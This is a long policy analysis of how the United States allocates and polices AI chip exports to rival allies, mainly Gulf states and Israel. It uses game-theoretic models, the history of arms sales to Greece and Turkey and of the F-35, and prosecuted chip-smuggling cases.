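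| Weight on the gap (k) | Patience needed, no patron | Patience needed, penalty of 3 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

At k = 1, the yearly penalty equals the yearly benefit of cooperating, yet the rivals still need more patience than two indifferent states with no patron. The penalty would have to reach 5 for both pairs to need the same patience.

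The cheat might also resent that its neighbour is not penalised. If the penalty also counts in the gap, each later year is worth −5 to the cheat and the patience needed drops to 0.47. So the objection about punishment is partly right, because a patron's threat has more effect on a state that has a rival, if the state believes the threat.

Rivalry looks worse once the cheated side's loss is counted. Blonski and Spagnolo, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, criticise the usual patience threshold for ignoring that loss. A member that keeps the rules while its rival cheats gets 0 when k is 0 and −5 when k is 1. If it thinks the rival has a 50% chance of cheating from the first year, it needs a discount factor of 0.87 to risk keeping the rules when k is 1, compared with 0.60 when k is 0. Rivals also have more reason than most members to expect each other to cheat.

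An uneven split does more harm than impatience. Suppose that keeping the rules gives one member 4 and the other 2. If k is 1, the member with 2 values the deal at zero, which is less than the 1 it would get if everybody cheated, so it will leave however patient it is. The same happens at any k above 0.5. Humain and G42 may have received identical ceilings in November 2025 for this reason. Saudi Arabia could not have vetoed the UAE's later promotion, but under a treaty that required its consent, it would have had good reason to refuse.

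The game also leaves out force, since its players can only cooperate or cheat each year. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* observes that the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma once one side can eliminate the other. Israel, for example, responded to Qatar's hosting of Hamas with force rather than by withdrawing from an agreement.

### How large is the gap term in practice?

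Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but finds that the effect weakens with more than two competitors. Everything a sole rival gains counts against a state, but a state with many partners can fall a little behind one and still pull ahead of several others. On this view, Pax Silica, with some two dozen members, should suffer less from any single feud.

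Other scholars have disputed this result. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of answering it. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, contends that the result depends on two inaccurate implicit assumptions. Adding members can also make an agreement harder to enforce. *A Theory of International Co-operation* proves, for one version of the prisoner's dilemma with many players, that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing treaty. Depending on the problem, that limit can be fewer than three countries or at least two hundred.

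For chips, how many states a member fears probably matters more than how many states belong to the alliance, and Gulf members fear only a few. Norway's joining is unlikely to make Qatari officials less worried about Israel's data centres. Snidal himself accepts that relative gains may shape the pattern of cooperation when a few states matter most.

Robert Powell's answer is more useful because it explains where k comes from. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) argues that a state's concern with relative gains depends on its circumstances and is not a fixed preference. If a neighbour could realistically use force, it may use its gains to attack, so the gap matters. If war is too damaging for either side to consider, a state can let its neighbour get richer. In *In Memoriam*, a tribute to Powell, Fearon, Lake and colleagues (2022) describe a recurrent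 theme in his work: conflict arises when states expect the balance of military power to turn against them and nobody can promise not to exploit the change.

Powell's account fits the pairs of rival allies quite well. Neither Japan nor South Korea expects the other to attack, so k should be low. It should be higher between Israel and Qatar. Between Saudi Arabia and the UAE, it presumably rose sharply in December 2025 and fell when they began to cooperate again in the autumn of 2026. Grieco thought Powell's model constructive but incomplete, because states may care about the gap for reasons other than fear of attack. Prestige is an obvious possibility for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which both want to be AI powers.

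### The patron's own dilemma

A patron that hopes to manage two rival members also has difficulty deciding how firmly to commit to each. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes two competing fears. Abandonment is a state's fear that an ally will not help when it should, and entrapment is its fear that an ally will drag it into a war it does not want. A firm promise reassures an ally but may also embolden it, while a vague promise keeps the ally cautious but may lead it to look for another protector.

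Snyder argues that a weak or ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm and explicit one works better against an opponent. The patron of rival allies cannot follow both halves of this advice, because the opponent is also an ally. Washington's 2025 guarantee to Qatar may discourage another Israeli strike, but it also weakens any threat to withdraw protection if Qatar misbehaves. Washington could try sending each ally a different private message, but Snyder warns that diplomatic channels leak.

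Vagueness can also be dangerous. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, tried to restrain France without losing it and to deter Germany without provoking it. Snyder notes that historians still disagree about whether a clear statement in 1914 could have prevented the war.

Chips fit the same pattern. If Washington promises a buyer ten years of supply, the buyer can plan and has less reason to look elsewhere, but Washington gives up much of its leverage. If it approves one order at a time, it keeps that leverage but gives the buyer a reason to talk to Huawei.

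### Separate deals or a treaty among equals

Under separate deals, each ally makes its promises to Washington. Qatar does not have to show Israel its data centres, and Israel has no vote on Qatar's penalties. Members then need to share little with each other, so much of the original argument's first premise no longer applies. Allies also have a reason to stay, since leaving would not stop a rival from buying. The United States has long used separate deals in East Asia, where it defends Japan and South Korea under two treaties, neither of which obliges the two countries to defend each other. When President Syngman Rhee wanted to keep fighting the Korean War in 1953, Washington used its promise of a treaty to make him tolerate the armistice, and it kept his army under the American-led UN command.

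Gulf governments have tried pooling their security, with poor results. Abdullah Alrebh, a sociologist writing for the Stimson Center in 2026, attributes the failures of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the six-member club of Gulf monarchies, to rulers who will not give up authority and disagree about who counts as a partner. The UAE and Bahrain have formal ties with Israel, Qatar hosts a Turkish base, and Oman stays friendly with Iran. An American plan for a Middle East Strategic Alliance stalled for similar reasons during Trump's first term. Alrebh expects deals on single issues, such as intelligence sharing, to work better than a broad treaty.

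That record is discouraging for a compute treaty, though members give up much more by accepting a joint military command than by agreeing on a common list of forbidden customers. Multilateral alliances also do not reliably reduce tension between their members. The political scientist Ronald Krebs argues that NATO worsened the dispute between Greece and Turkey.

Separate deals have a drawback that grows over time. American licences are confidential, so each ally must guess what the other received, and a suspicious ally will guess high. A treaty with published terms would remove some of the guessing. It would also bind the United States, which separate deals barely do. For now, separate deals still look like the better way to hold a pair such as Israel and Qatar together, but they depend almost entirely on the allies believing Washington.

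### When allies believe the threat to cut supply

In the worked example, the patron's penalty was certain. If a state with k at 1 believes the penalty has a 50% chance, the patience it needs rises from 0.58 to 0.67. If it believes the chance is one in three, it needs 0.70, which is most of the way back to the level needed without a patron.

Washington's threats have worked best before the chips are delivered. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) recounts how Microsoft took a $1.5 billion stake in G42 in 2024, in a deal that included an American board seat and pushed G42 to unwind its ties with Huawei. The chip licence for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE also restricted access by staff from embargoed countries. The reported delay to Gulf shipments in 2025 suggests that Washington will withhold chips, but that dispute was about investment money, so the Emiratis can learn little from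 it about what would happen if a tenant in Abu Dhabi turned out to be working for the Chinese military.

Once the chips are running, punishment costs the patron more. Nvidia loses sales and Microsoft loses the value of its stake. The American companies on the UAE's approved list would lobby against sanctions because their own data centres would be affected. Emirati investment in American AI infrastructure also lets Abu Dhabi threaten retaliation. As the two countries do more business, a cut-off would hurt the UAE more, but an American president would be less likely to order one. A small penalty, such as a six-month delay to the next order, is therefore a more credible threat than a complete embargo. *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2023), which studies a different setting, similarly finds that one heavy mechanism seldom secures lasting cooperation,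 and that moderate, targeted measures work better when they also lengthen the period over which the players expect to benefit.

Changes of government weaken the threat further. The Diffusion Rule lasted less than four months under the administration that inherited it, and an ally facing a penalty in the last year of a presidency might reasonably wait for the next one. Changes of government also make the promise of continued chip supply less credible. A state gives up a profitable customer because it expects to keep receiving chips, so it gains less by complying if a new president may stop the supply anyway.

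Washington can make its threats more believable by having penalties take effect unless someone stops them. War on the Rocks proposes contracts under which a buyer's computing quota shrinks automatically if forbidden companies or people gain access, and recovers only after inspectors verify a fix. Similarly, under the July 2026 rule, G42's approval lapses in April 2027 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security extends it. A president who would never order a cut-off might let a deadline pass. But officials can also extend deadlines quietly, and the threat is weaker if a company expects an extension.

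When Washington punishes one of two rival allies, it helps the other. Riyadh would see a penalty against Saudi Arabia as a victory for Abu Dhabi, especially if the evidence came from Emirati intelligence. American officials who want to stay on good terms with both countries may therefore decide not to investigate closely. They would find it easier to penalize Saudi Arabia if they had already punished the UAE for the same offence.

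## What arms sales to rival allies show

American officials who license AI chips must decide how many each regional rival should get, find out what it does with them, and choose a response if it breaks the terms. Officials who handle arms sales have far more experience with these tasks. The United States has required licences for AI chips bound for the Gulf only since late 2023, but it has armed Greece and Turkey since the late 1940s and has sold fighter aircraft to both Israel and Saudi Arabia for about half a century.

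### Greece, Turkey and the 7:10 ratio

Greece and Turkey joined NATO together in 1952. On 15 July 1974 the military government in Athens backed a coup in Cyprus by officers who wanted to unite the island with Greece. Turkey invaded five days later, and by mid-August its army held more than a third of Cyprus. Turkey fought with American weapons, which it had accepted on condition that it used them only for limited purposes such as self-defence. Turkish pilots mistook one of their own destroyers, the Kocatepe, for a Greek ship and sank it, because both navies sailed American-built destroyers of the same type.

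Congress cut off arms to Turkey in February 1975 over President Ford's objections. Within days Turkish Cypriot leaders proclaimed a state in the north. That summer Turkey halted American operations at bases on its territory, including posts that listened in on the Soviet Union, so Washington lost intelligence on its main opponent. Congress relaxed the embargo the same year and lifted it in 1978, although Turkish troops still occupied northern Cyprus, as they do today. Turkey had meanwhile founded Aselsan, now its largest defence electronics company, to depend less on foreign suppliers.

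When Congress lifted the ban, it required American aid to preserve the military balance between Greece and Turkey but did not define that balance. Lawmakers, many of them attentive to Greek American voters, settled on an informal rule that Greece would get $7 in military aid for every $10 that went to Turkey. Presidents usually asked for more for Turkey, which had over four times as many people and a border with the Soviet Union. If a president requested $600 million for Turkey and $280 million for Greece, Congress could restore the ratio by cutting Turkey to $400 million or by raising Greece to $420 million, so aid to one country became a reason to give more to the other.

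The practice lasted until the United States wound down its grants and loans to both countries in the 1990s. It was easy to run because Congress approved the aid to both countries, so nobody had to inspect a base or trust a rival's figures. But aid is a poor measure of military strength, and the ratio left out what each country bought with its own money and how well it trained its pilots.

The ratio also did not prevent crises. Greece and Turkey came close to fighting in 1987 over oil exploration in the Aegean, and again in January 1996 over two uninhabited islets, Imia (Kardak in Turkish), where three Greek officers died in a helicopter crash. They have not gone to war since 1974. The ratio may have helped, but so may the memory of Cyprus, American mediation and the damage a war would do to two countries that depend partly on tourism. One pair of states is not enough evidence to separate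 these causes.

### Did NATO make the quarrel worse?

Ronald Krebs argues in *Perverse Institutionalism* (1999) that small states that fear a powerful enemy can't risk quarrelling with their neighbours. In his account, an American guarantee against the Soviet Union freed Greece and Turkey to pursue their own, conflicting aims, and American weapons made each a greater threat to the other. NATO membership also let them link separate disputes. Greece left the alliance's military command after Turkey invaded Cyprus, for instance, and Turkey delayed Greece's return until 1980 in a dispute over who would control the Aegean.

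The timing fits Krebs's claim, since Greece and Turkey got on well in the early 1950s and fell out within a few years of joining NATO. But Greek Cypriots began their armed revolt against British rule in 1955, and that would probably have divided Greece and Turkey even if they had not been allies. Krebs's claim also applies only to small allies that rely on a great power for protection and have different priorities from it, which describes the Gulf states fairly well.

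Jeremy Pressman is more hopeful in *Warring Friends* (2008). He finds that allies often restrain one another, and that a strong ally usually succeeds when it decides to use its power to do so. An alliance gives a strong member the means to restrain its allies but does not guarantee that it will try.

Cyprus offers a rough test of Pressman's view. In June 1964, as Turkey prepared to invade, President Johnson wrote to the Turkish prime minister, İsmet İnönü, that Turkey could not use American-supplied weapons in the invasion and that NATO might not defend Turkey if the Soviet Union responded. Turkey called off the invasion. In 1974 Washington sent an envoy but made no comparable threat, and Turkey invaded. Pressman's account would predict both outcomes. But Turkey had few landing craft in 1964 and spent the next decade building them, so it might have been harder to stop in 1974 even if Washington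 had repeated its threat. Turkish politicians still cite Johnson's letter as proof that their country should not depend on American arms.

Krebs and Pressman can both be right. Protection may leave rivals freer to quarrel, and the patron may then be able to stop the quarrel before it becomes a war, as the Clinton administration did over the islets in 1996 after a night of telephone calls. But a president has to be willing to make those calls and to risk whatever else he wants from the two countries.

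### The S-400 and the F-35

Turkey was a partner in building the F-35, the American stealth fighter, until 2019, when Washington removed it from the programme because it had taken delivery of the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that Moscow could use the system to learn about the aircraft, according to Finley (2026), in *Trump says Turkey has agreed to remove Russian defense systems*. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, has said that his country had already invested $1.4 billion. Also in 2019, Congress prohibited F-35 sales to Turkey for as long as it kept the S-400s, and in 2020 Washington imposed sanctions on a major Turkish defence company.

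The dispute was about Russia, but it changed the military balance between Turkey and Greece. Turkey asked instead for new F-16s, an older type of jet, and Washington held off on approving the sale while Turkey delayed Sweden's entry into NATO. Turkey ratified Sweden's membership in January 2024. Days later, the State Department notified Congress of two sales on the same day. Turkey would get 40 new F-16s and 79 upgrade kits for about $23 billion, and Greece would get up to 40 of the more advanced F-35s for about $8.6 billion.

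That arrangement soon loosened. Greece signed for its first 20 F-35s in July 2024. Turkey dropped most of the upgrade package a few months later, saying that its own industry could do the work, and in October 2025 it ordered 20 Typhoon fighters from Britain. It also sought used Typhoons from Qatar and Oman. Washington had controlled the quality of the American aircraft each country received, but it could not stop Turkey from buying European ones.

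President Trump then set out to reverse the ban. At a NATO summit in Ankara in July 2026, he announced that he would lift the 2020 sanctions (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). On 1 December he said that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" the S-400s, and the Turkish defence ministry did not immediately comment (Holland and Pamuk, 2026, *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*). Three days later, the Pentagon's position was that nothing had changed while Turkey still had the system, according to the Greek defence news site Onalert (2026, *Καμία αλλαγή στην θέση των ΗΠΑ για την πώληση των F-35*).

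Greece has worked against the sale of F-35s to Turkey throughout. Its defence minister, Nikos Dendias, said that Greece "would not welcome" Turkey getting either F-35s or engines for the fighter it is developing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Greek officials worried about possible deal between US, Turkey for F-35s*. Skai.gr's *Παρέμβαση της ομογένειας στο Κογκρέσο κατά της πώλησης μαχητικών F-35 στην Τουρκία* (2026) reports that diaspora groups have written to all 535 members of Congress, citing the security of American technology and Turkey's conduct towards Greece, Cyprus and Israel. A rival with supporters in the supplier's legislature can contest a sale long after the two presidents have agreed on it.

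Congress's condition has survived three presidential terms, whereas the Diffusion Rule for chips lasted less than four months. One reason is that the condition is in a statute, so a president cannot drop it by announcement. It is also easy to check, because Turkey either has the missiles or doesn't, and their launchers and radars are too big to hide for long. At present, a condition that a data centre serve no forbidden customer is neither set in statute nor easy to check.

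Even so, a clear condition can shift the problem to another country. Turkey has been in talks since July to transfer its S-400s to the UAE, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Xinhua's *Trump pledges F-35 sales to Türkiye after Ankara gives up S-400 system* (2026). Russia also attaches end-user terms to its weapons, and Pamuk and Hayatsever note that it was unclear whether Moscow would accept a transfer. If the missiles did go to Abu Dhabi, the UAE, which once tried to buy F-35s itself, would acquire the system that kept Turkey from buying them.

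### Israel's qualitative military edge

The United States aims to preserve Israel's military superiority rather than a regional balance. Since 2008, American law has defined Israel's qualitative military edge as, in essence, "the ability to counter and defeat any credible conventional military threat" from a state, coalition or armed group, with minimal damage and casualties, by using superior weapons in sufficient quantity. Section 36(h) of the Arms Export Control Act requires the government to determine that each major arms sale to any other Middle Eastern country will not harm that edge.

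A sale to a Gulf state goes through several steps:

1. The buyer sends a request, and the Pentagon and the State Department assess the weapon, the buyer and the effect on the region. American officials consult Israel.
2. The State Department sounds out the foreign affairs committees in Congress, whose leaders can delay a sale informally for months.
3. The department formally notifies Congress, including its finding on Israel's edge.
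4. Congress has thirty days to pass a resolution against the sale. The president can veto the resolution, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both chambers.
5. The two governments sign a contract, and deliveries may follow years later.

Neither Israel nor the buyer sees how the Pentagon reaches its finding. Amir Eshel, who commanded Israel's air force from 2012 to 2017, writes in The Jerusalem Post that the process is classified and open to broad interpretation, and that Israel cannot see the detailed criteria. He adds that a qualitative edge is harder to assess than the number of tanks and planes. Eshel has a reason to stress the danger, because he wants Washington to offset any Saudi F-35s with more aircraft for Israel, upgrades that no other country can buy, and a share in the next American fighter.

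Such offsets have a long history. When Israel opposed improvements to Saudi Arabia's F-15s in the 1980s, Congress let the sale through and Israel received $600 million in extra military aid and 15 more F-15s, according to The New Arab's *Will growing Gulf-US security ties impact Israel's qualitative military edge?* (2025). Washington also assured Israel in 1978 that Saudi Arabia would not station its F-15s at Tabuk, an air base near the Israeli border. That promise held for 25 years, until Saudi Arabia moved some there during the US-led war in Iraq in 2003. They stayed despite Israeli protests.

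### F-35s for the Gulf

In November 2020, two months after the UAE normalised relations with Israel, the Trump administration notified Congress of a proposed arms package for the UAE worth about $23 billion, including 50 F-35s and 18 armed drones. Israel dropped its initial objection after Washington promised to improve Israel's own military capabilities, and the Senate narrowly rejected attempts to block the sale. The UAE had therefore overcome the objections that usually stop Arab buyers.

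The UAE suspended the F-35 talks in December 2021. Its stated reason was "sovereign operational restrictions" on how it could use the aircraft, according to Defense One's *China gains, US loses ground in Mideast arms market*. American officials were also worried about the UAE's use of Huawei's telecoms equipment. The strict conditions protected the F-35's secrets, but the UAE signed a $19 billion contract with France for 80 Rafale fighters that same month.

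Defense One attributes a wider decline in the Middle East's share of American arms exports to the policy on Israel's edge. That share fell from 50% in the five years to 2018 to 38% in the five years to 2023. Saudi Arabia bought Chinese armed drones after Washington refused to sell it the American MQ-9 Reaper. The drone purchases are convincing evidence that Saudi Arabia replaced American weapons with Chinese ones, because the refusal came first and the Chinese drones did a similar job. The fall in the region's share is weaker evidence because it also depends on how much everyone else bought, and European orders rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine.

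The question arose again on 17 September 2026, when the State Department approved a possible sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia for an estimated $24.3 billion. The sale would mark "a significant policy shift", according to Al-Monitor's *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Israel is the only country in the Middle East that flies the aircraft. The Saudi fleet would be about as large as Israel's 50, according to i24NEWS's *US moves ahead with $24.3 billion F-35 sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026).

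The department's notice nevertheless stated that the sale "will not alter the military balance in the region", according to Ynet's *US approves potential $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia* (2026). That can be true only if Israel's aircraft, weapons or pilots remain better in ways that counting aircraft doesn't show. Israel National News' *Israel concerned Saudi F-35 sale could undermine IDF’s military edge* (2026) reports that Israel's defence establishment opposes the sale. Israeli officials had earlier asked Washington to make it conditional on Saudi Arabia normalising relations with Israel, as the UAE had done, but the administration went ahead without that condition.

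American intelligence agencies also raised concerns about China. Ynet describes a Defense Intelligence Agency report that covers Chinese military access to Saudi bases, Chinese telecoms equipment in the kingdom, and whether Saudi Arabia could secure the buildings that would house the F-35's most sensitive systems. American officials had the same fears about the UAE in 2021 and later about its data centres. The sale was still a proposal when the State Department announced it, and Morganbesser (2026), in *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale*, expected opposition in Congress. Riyadh had not yet signed a contract or received any aircraft.

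Section 36(h) has proved quite flexible in less than twenty years, since officials can meet it by withholding a weapon, selling a weaker version or giving Israel something better. But it still requires them to make a finding and consult Israel before a sale, which gives Israel an occasion to ask for compensation. Chips have no equivalent requirement. The Commerce Department licenses them as commercial goods under a different statute, so no official had to determine how G42's or Humain's chips would affect Israel's military edge.

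### Weapons that moved on

Buyers of American arms promise not to pass them to anyone else without the US government's consent. The State Department and the Pentagon check a sample of deliveries. In February 2019 CNN reported that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had handed American-made armoured vehicles and anti-tank missiles to militias in Yemen, including hardline Salafi groups and fighters with links to al-Qaeda. Some of the vehicles had reached the Houthis, whom the Saudi-led coalition was fighting.

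The UAE faced few consequences after armoured vehicles ended up with unauthorised recipients. In May 2020 the State Department notified Congress of a possible sale to the UAE of more than 4,500 surplus vehicles of the same broad type.

Libya shows how easily inspectors can blame the wrong country. The UAE backed Khalifa Haftar, a commander who attacked the internationally recognised government in Tripoli in 2019. That June, government forces captured a base from him and found American Javelin missiles there. Press reports traced them to a sale to the UAE, which denied owning them. Two weeks later France acknowledged that the missiles were its own. United Nations investigators did document Emirati supplies to Haftar, but much of that equipment came from Russia, China and the UAE's own factories. A serial number can establish where a missile started out if the supplier's records are right,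 but not who handed it over.

Washington was much tougher on Israel. In the late 1990s Israel agreed to sell China the Phalcon, an airborne radar system that would have helped Chinese aircraft in a war over Taiwan. The radar was Israeli, so the ban on passing American weapons to other countries did not clearly apply. The Clinton administration and members of Congress threatened Israel's military aid, and Israel cancelled the sale in July 2000 and later compensated China. A few years later, China sent Israeli-made Harpy attack drones back for work that Washington regarded as an upgrade. The Pentagon froze cooperation on several projects, the director general of Israel's defence ministry left his post, and Israel agreed to consult Washington on sensitive exports. Israel then set up a stricter export licensing system.

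Israel was the closer ally and had the better legal argument, yet it faced heavier consequences than the UAE. The most likely reason is who would have received the equipment. Washington feared a Chinese radar plane far more than a Yemeni militia with armoured trucks, especially one on the side it supported. If officials treat chips the same way, they will act quickly when a Gulf data centre serves a Chinese laboratory, and slowly when it serves an armed group in Sudan or Yemen that worries only a neighbouring state. Saudi Arabia had to deal with the alleged weapons at Mukalla on its own.

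### What statistical studies find

Political scientists have tried to measure in larger samples whether arms lead to war. The best-known early study, Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race, 23 (82%) ended in war, compared with three of the other 71 (4%).

Much of the gap came from Wallace counting the world wars as many separate wars, one for each pair of opponents. When Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983 with different rules, only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and most wars began without such a build-up. There is no single figure for the risk, because the estimate depends on the rules used.

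Arms imports are a closer parallel to AI chips than great-power arms races are, but they are harder to study because governments that expect a war buy weapons. Volker Krause's *Hazardous Weapons?* (2004) linked arms from major powers to greater involvement in military disputes between 1950 and 1995. Some of that link must reflect buyers arming for conflicts they already expected.

Pamp and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *The Build-up of Coercive Capacities*, a study of civil conflict. Using more than half a century of data, they estimated two equations together, one for arms imports and one for the outbreak of fighting. Imports did not cause conflict by themselves, but they raised its probability in countries where other conditions already made fighting likely. If the same holds between states, chips would add little to the risk of conflict between Japan and South Korea and rather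 more to the risk between Israel and its neighbours, but the study did not cover wars between states.

*Bases, Bullets, and Ballots* (2015), a study of Colombia by Oeindrila Dube and Suresh Naidu, gives an idea of how much military aid can leak. Dube and Naidu compared municipalities with and without a military base as American military aid rose and fell. When aid rose by 1%, attacks by paramilitary groups, which often colluded with the army, rose about 1.5% more in municipalities with bases. Guerrilla attacks did not change. The comparison is persuasive because aid levels depended largely on decisions in Washington, not on events in particular towns. However, diversion was easy in Colombia because the army and paramilitaries shared an enemy and lived side by side.

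Patrons often justify such sales by saying they bring influence. Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011) tested this claim on recipients from 1990 to 2004 in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*. With few exceptions, countries that got more military aid cooperated less with American foreign policy, and Washington did not reliably reward cooperation with more aid. Washington may have given the most aid to the governments it most needed to win over, which would produce the same pattern. Even so, these data show little sign of the steady leverage that supporters of conditional supply assume.

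None of these studies isolates the effect of arms sales to rival allies. There are too few such pairs, and their arms supplies change along with everything else in their relations with the patron. The studies give reason to worry about sending arms to places that are already dangerous, but they don't estimate how much a given shipment adds to the danger.

### A ratio of chips

Suppose Washington wanted to hold two rivals, A and B, to the old 7:10 ratio. This is fairly simple with aircraft. A gets 70 fighters, B gets 100 of the same model, and Washington can count them on the runway by satellite. The aircraft fly for thirty years or more. A newer model or a better missile would upset the ratio, but Washington would know years ahead and could plan the next sale around it.

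If the allies were buying chips instead of fighters, a 7:10 ratio could hold while A overtook B in computing power. In this example, A starts with 7,000 chips and B with 10,000, and each chip does one unit of work. Then a new generation arrives that does two units per chip. A buys 7,000 of the new chips. B's order for 10,000 is held up by a review of its customers, so it buys 10,000 of the old model, which is in stock. A now has 14,000 chips and B has 20,000, which is still 7:10, but A has 21,000 units of computing power and B has 20,000.

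| Stage | A's units | B's units | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold old chips | 7,000 | 10,000 | 0.70 |
| A adds new chips, B adds old ones | 21,000 | 20,000 | 1.05 |
| A also rents 5,000 new chips abroad | 31,000 | 20,000 | 1.55 |
| Military use only: A 10%, B 50% | 3,100 | 10,000 | 0.31 |
| Military use only: A raises its share to 50% | 15,500 | 10,000 | 1.55 |

The numbers are invented, apart from the doubling, which is modest for recent chips. Washington could prevent the jump to 1.05 by counting processing power instead of chips, as the Diffusion Rule did. But it would have to recalculate with every delivery, and delaying one side's order by a few months would still open a gap.

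Rented chips are harder to count. If A rents 5,000 chips in another country, none of them cross A's border, so A's export licences don't change. To count them, Washington would need reports from every large cloud company about every customer connected to A, including private firms that might be working for A's government, and B would have to believe those reports.

The last two rows of the table show the most serious problem with using a ratio. Between them, A goes from less than a third of B's military computing power to one and a half times as much. A does this by changing what its servers work on, without buying or renting anything. A hall that trains a language model for banks looks the same from outside as one that picks targets from drone footage, and uses about as much electricity. B cannot see how much of A's computing power is military, so a cautious planner in B will compare B's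 10,000 military units with all 31,000 of A's units and ask Washington for more chips. Fighter squadrons don't raise this difficulty because their purpose is clearly military.

A supplier can turn off rented chips, which it cannot do with aircraft it has sold. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry of Israel, a close American ally, within weeks of a report in *The Guardian* that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. But journalists uncovered this use long after it began. A shutdown can also be only an inconvenience to a customer with a second supplier, and *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article.

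An error in the ratio matters less as the chips age, whereas a squadron sold by mistake stays for decades. But old chips can be passed on, as surplus tanks were. After a 1990 treaty limited conventional forces in Europe, richer NATO countries gave surplus tanks to poorer members, including Greece and Turkey, instead of scrapping them all. Arms control in central Europe therefore added weapons on both sides of the Aegean. A Gulf state that replaces its chips every three years will have tens of thousands of old ones to sell or give away, and a licence has to cover those too.

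The equal ceilings for Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 were the closest Washington has come to setting a ratio for chip exports to the two rivals. When it later exempted G42 from licences, no statute required it to compensate Riyadh.

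## Whether rivalry makes chips more likely to reach forbidden users

Forbidden users can buy exported chips from traders who order servers under a false name and resell them across a border. They can also rent time on chips held lawfully in an approved data centre, or have an approved owner do the computing and send them the results. In Yemen, Gulf governments passed American weapons to militias. But in the known chip cases, prosecutors accuse traders and company staff, and many of the routes run through Singapore and Malaysia, which are on decent terms with each other.

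### The resale cases

Prosecutors in the United States and Singapore brought the main cases of 2025 and 2026. Apart from the guilty pleas, these are allegations.

| Case | Goods | Route | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro (New York) | Servers with Nvidia chips, worth about $2.5 billion | Southeast Asia to China | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
| Operation Gatekeeper (Texas) | H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million | United States to China and Hong Kong | One guilty plea, two pleas of not guilty |
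| Florida | 400 A100 chips sent; agents stopped ten supercomputers and 50 H200 chips | Malaysia and Thailand to China | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 |
| Singapore | 917 servers in the newest charges | Singapore to Malaysia, then uncertain | Five people and six companies face charges |

The New York case is by far the largest. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro, and two other men. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the scheme to about October 2023, the month Washington tightened its chip rules. Prosecutors say the men hid the Chinese buyers behind a pass-through company. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker charged with Liaw, pleaded guilty in October 2026, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Super Micro says the men broke its policies.

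On 8 December prosecutors added to the case a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, whom they accuse of diverting servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives the indictment's timeline. Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Liaw then allegedly had Sun order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that June. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips.

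AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026. By then Nvidia had been refusing to sell to the company for seventeen months.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors charge people with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use the servers. Police acted on an anonymous tip in early 2025. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that servers from Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, went to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia, and that the authorities have seized assets worth 56 million Singapore dollars. The newest charges concern 41 purchases between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). If each of the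 917 servers held the usual eight chips, the purchases included over 7,000 chips.

Two American smuggling cases surfaced within a month of each other in late 2025. CyberScoop describes how a Florida group routed chips through Malaysia and Thailand. The Wire China notes that the Justice Department announced the other case, Operation Gatekeeper, on the same day Washington decided to let Nvidia sell China a chip that made up much of the seized or smuggled stock. Federal agents have since arrested a California company owner whom they accuse of helping to smuggle over $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

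Money is enough to explain these cases. Introl, a company that installs data-centre hardware, puts the Chinese price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips at $420,000 to $490,000, about 50% above the American price. A seller can make a profit of more than $100,000 on each. The messages prosecutors quote in the New York case are about sales. Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order 256 servers quickly and "catch up the early market share".

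No government has been publicly accused of letting chips through to hurt a neighbour. The closest thing to a rivalry along the main smuggling route is between Singapore and Malaysia, which have argued over water, airspace and islets since they separated in 1965. But Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, describes the two countries working together against smuggling.

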